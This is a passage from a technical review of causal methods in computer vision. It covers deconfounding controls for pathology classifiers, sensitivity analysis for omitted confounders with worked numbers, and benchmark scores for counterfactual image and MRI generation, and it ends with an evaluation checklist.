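Evidence from microscope slides of tissue is harder to interpret. *Interventional Bag Multi-Instance Learning On Whole-Slide Pathological Images* (2023) reports 1.43% higher accuracy with a fixed dictionary than with one updated during training, and similar results for a wide range of dictionary sizes. If the dictionary entries were strata, very coarse ones should leave some confounding and lower the score, although a few large groups might be enough for a simple confounder. *The Role of Graph-based MIL and Interventional Training in the Generalization* (2025) uses the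 same approach but says that the causal graph is unknown and that its dictionary entries are clusters that "likely" represent visual biases such as variations in staining. Without a graph, we can't tell whether staining is a confounder, a mediator or a collider, and control experiments can't make up for the missing graph.

Random strata gave clearer evidence about CaaM, which lost most of its gain on NICO when they replaced its learned groups. This result does not show whether the learned groups corresponded to contexts. Similarly, the mask control for CONTA tests whether any extra mask would help, but not whether the context term adjusts for a confounder.

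### How strong a missing confounder would have to be

A method may pass these controls and still omit a confounder. *Deconfounded Visual Grounding* (2021) concedes that nobody can control for every confounder in an unobserved set, and uses a substitute. Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an omitted confounder would have to be to change the conclusion.

In the invented collection of 1,000 photographs, P(bird | do(texture)) was 0.62. Suppose that among the photographs without the texture, annotators labelled 36 of the 60 sky pictures and 128 of the 640 ground pictures "bird". These shares are 0.60 and 0.20, so

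P(bird | do(no texture)) = 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.32,

and the estimated average causal effect of the texture is 0.62 − 0.32 = 0.30.

Now suppose that some photographers used a long lens and nobody recorded it. The lens raises the probability of the label "bird" by δ, whatever the context and texture. Within each context, photographers used it for a share p₁ of the textured photographs and p₀ of the others. The adjusted comparison then attributes δ(p₁ − p₀) to the texture by mistake. The lens would account for the entire estimate if

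δ(p₁ − p₀) = 0.30.

With p₁ = 0.8 and p₀ = 0.2, δ would have to be 0.50 for the lens to explain the whole effect. If δ is below 0.30, the lens cannot explain all of it, however unevenly photographers used the lens.

We can judge whether a lens could plausibly have this much influence by comparing it with sky. Sky raises the share of "bird" labels by 0.40 and appears in 80% of the textured photographs but only about 9% of the others, so it adds 0.40 × (0.80 − 0.09) ≈ 0.29 to the unadjusted difference. To cancel the estimate, the lens would have to distort the sky-adjusted comparison slightly more than sky distorted the unadjusted one. A weaker lens could still reduce the estimate enough for its confidence interval to include zero.

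An omitted confounder can also hide a real effect. Israel and colleagues give a linear example in which z has variance 1, x = 3z plus noise with standard deviation 0.5, and y = 2x − 6z plus noise. Setting x one unit higher raises y by 2 on average, but someone who did not record z would observe a slope of

2 + (3 × −6)/(3² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.05.

Sensitivity analysis requires an estimate of a causal effect, such as a change in the share of "bird" labels. A two-point gain in test accuracy is not such an estimate, so the analysis does not apply to it.

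### Scoring counterfactual images

Editing an image avoids the problem of unrecorded confounders, provided that the edit changed what it was supposed to change. Since there is usually no correct counterfactual image for comparison, benchmarks rely on indirect scores. Let F(x, a, a′) be the image that a model produces from x when someone changes the attributes from a to a′. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) defines three of the usual scores:

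composition = distance between x and F(x, a, a)
reversibility = distance between x and F(F(x, a, a′), a′, a)
effectiveness = error between a′ and the attributes that a predictor reads from F(x, a, a′).

Composition measures how much an image changes when no edit is made, and reversibility measures how much it remains changed after an edit is reversed. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model that always returns the original image scores perfectly on both. Benchmarks therefore add effectiveness, realism (usually measured by FID) and minimality, which measures whether the edit changed anything it should have left alone.

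*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) compared deep structural causal models on digits, faces and slices of brain scans. The hierarchical VAE, which stores information about an image at several levels of detail, did best on most scores. The table shows its results on the brain scans; lower numbers are better.

| Image model | Composition, one pass | Error after setting ventricle volume | FID |
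|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 18.9 | 0.20 | 278.2 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 3.4 | 0.04 | 74.7 |
| GAN | 24.3 | 0.22 | 113.7 |

Faces were harder. Melistas and colleagues changed one attribute at a time and used classifiers to check the result, measuring agreement with an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The hierarchical VAE scored 0.95 for gender, 0.65 for age, 0.61 for baldness and 0.44 for beards. It worked on faces of 64 × 64 pixels but failed at 256 × 256.

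Melistas and colleagues have to assume that the classifiers identify the attributes correctly, but the classifiers were trained on the same kind of confounded photographs as the image models. If hardly any women in the training set have beards, a classifier may fail to detect a well-drawn beard on a woman. A low score can therefore result from a poor edit or a poor classifier, and someone has to look at the pictures to tell which.

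Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation*, adapted six models to change the volume of one brain region in a three-dimensional scan. A plain VAE reached the requested volumes most accurately, with errors between 0.016 and 0.041 on a scale from −1 to 1, but produced blurred images. All six models also changed other regions. For the frontal and occipital lobes, the cingulate cortex and the insula, errors were larger when the region was supposed to stay the same than when it was the target. The models were trained on scans of people aged 55 to 96. On scans of people aged 12 to 28, the plain VAE's error for the ventricles rose from 0.028 to 0.488, while the hierarchical VAE's stayed at 0.082.

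In Sun and colleagues' causal graph, each volume affects the scan but not the other volumes, so if editing one volume changes another, that change counts as a fault. If the graph had arrows between neighbouring regions, some of these changes would be acceptable. A minimality score should therefore penalise a change in an attribute only if the edited attribute does not affect it.

Realism scores need a reference too. An edited image shares most of its pixels with the original, so comparing it with a set that includes the original makes the edit look more realistic than it is. *Falcon* (2026) compares edited X-rays with held-out real ones, and compares real X-rays with each other as a baseline. On a version of FID, where lower is better, the real images scored 4.08, the edited ones 6.72, and images with the edited region filled with zeros 32.74. Other realism scores can mislead. In *Pinpoint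 Counterfactuals* (2024), fully synthetic images scored better than real photographs on some of them.

A method can also score well on one measure while damaging images. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) compares two methods for editing faces until a separate classifier detects the target attribute. The older method succeeded on 99.84% of images, slightly more often than the new one, but it more often damaged the picture so badly that a face detector failed. The new method reduced such failures by 36.4%, to 2.44% of images. For medical images, *DeCoDEx* (2024) also measures whether an edit leaves a known artefact, such as a medical device, unchanged.

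*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared automatic scores with people's ratings on three datasets. Using more scores to predict the ratings did not make the predictions more accurate and often made them less accurate. People's ratings are not a test of causality either, because an explanation can be convincing and still be wrong about the classifier.

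Some benchmarks described as "counterfactual" have a different purpose. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) uses 3,276 prompts to test whether models can draw both factual scenes and scenes in which a real-world law is different. A good result on this test would not show that a model can change one attribute of a given photograph and keep the rest.

### A checklist

For a study that claims to have found or removed a causal influence:

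1. Identify the cause, the outcome and the graph, and check whether the outcome is a label or a network's prediction.
2. Look for a test on data with a known effect, and check that it satisfies positivity.
3. Compare the full method with controls that have the same architecture, tuning and number of training runs.
4. Check whether the gain depends on the supposed confounder, and whether the method also helps where there is no confounding.
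5. For an effect computed from existing data, ask how strong a missing confounder would have to be, compared with the strongest recorded one.
6. For edited images, read the scores for the intended change, unintended changes and realism together, then look at a random sample of the images.
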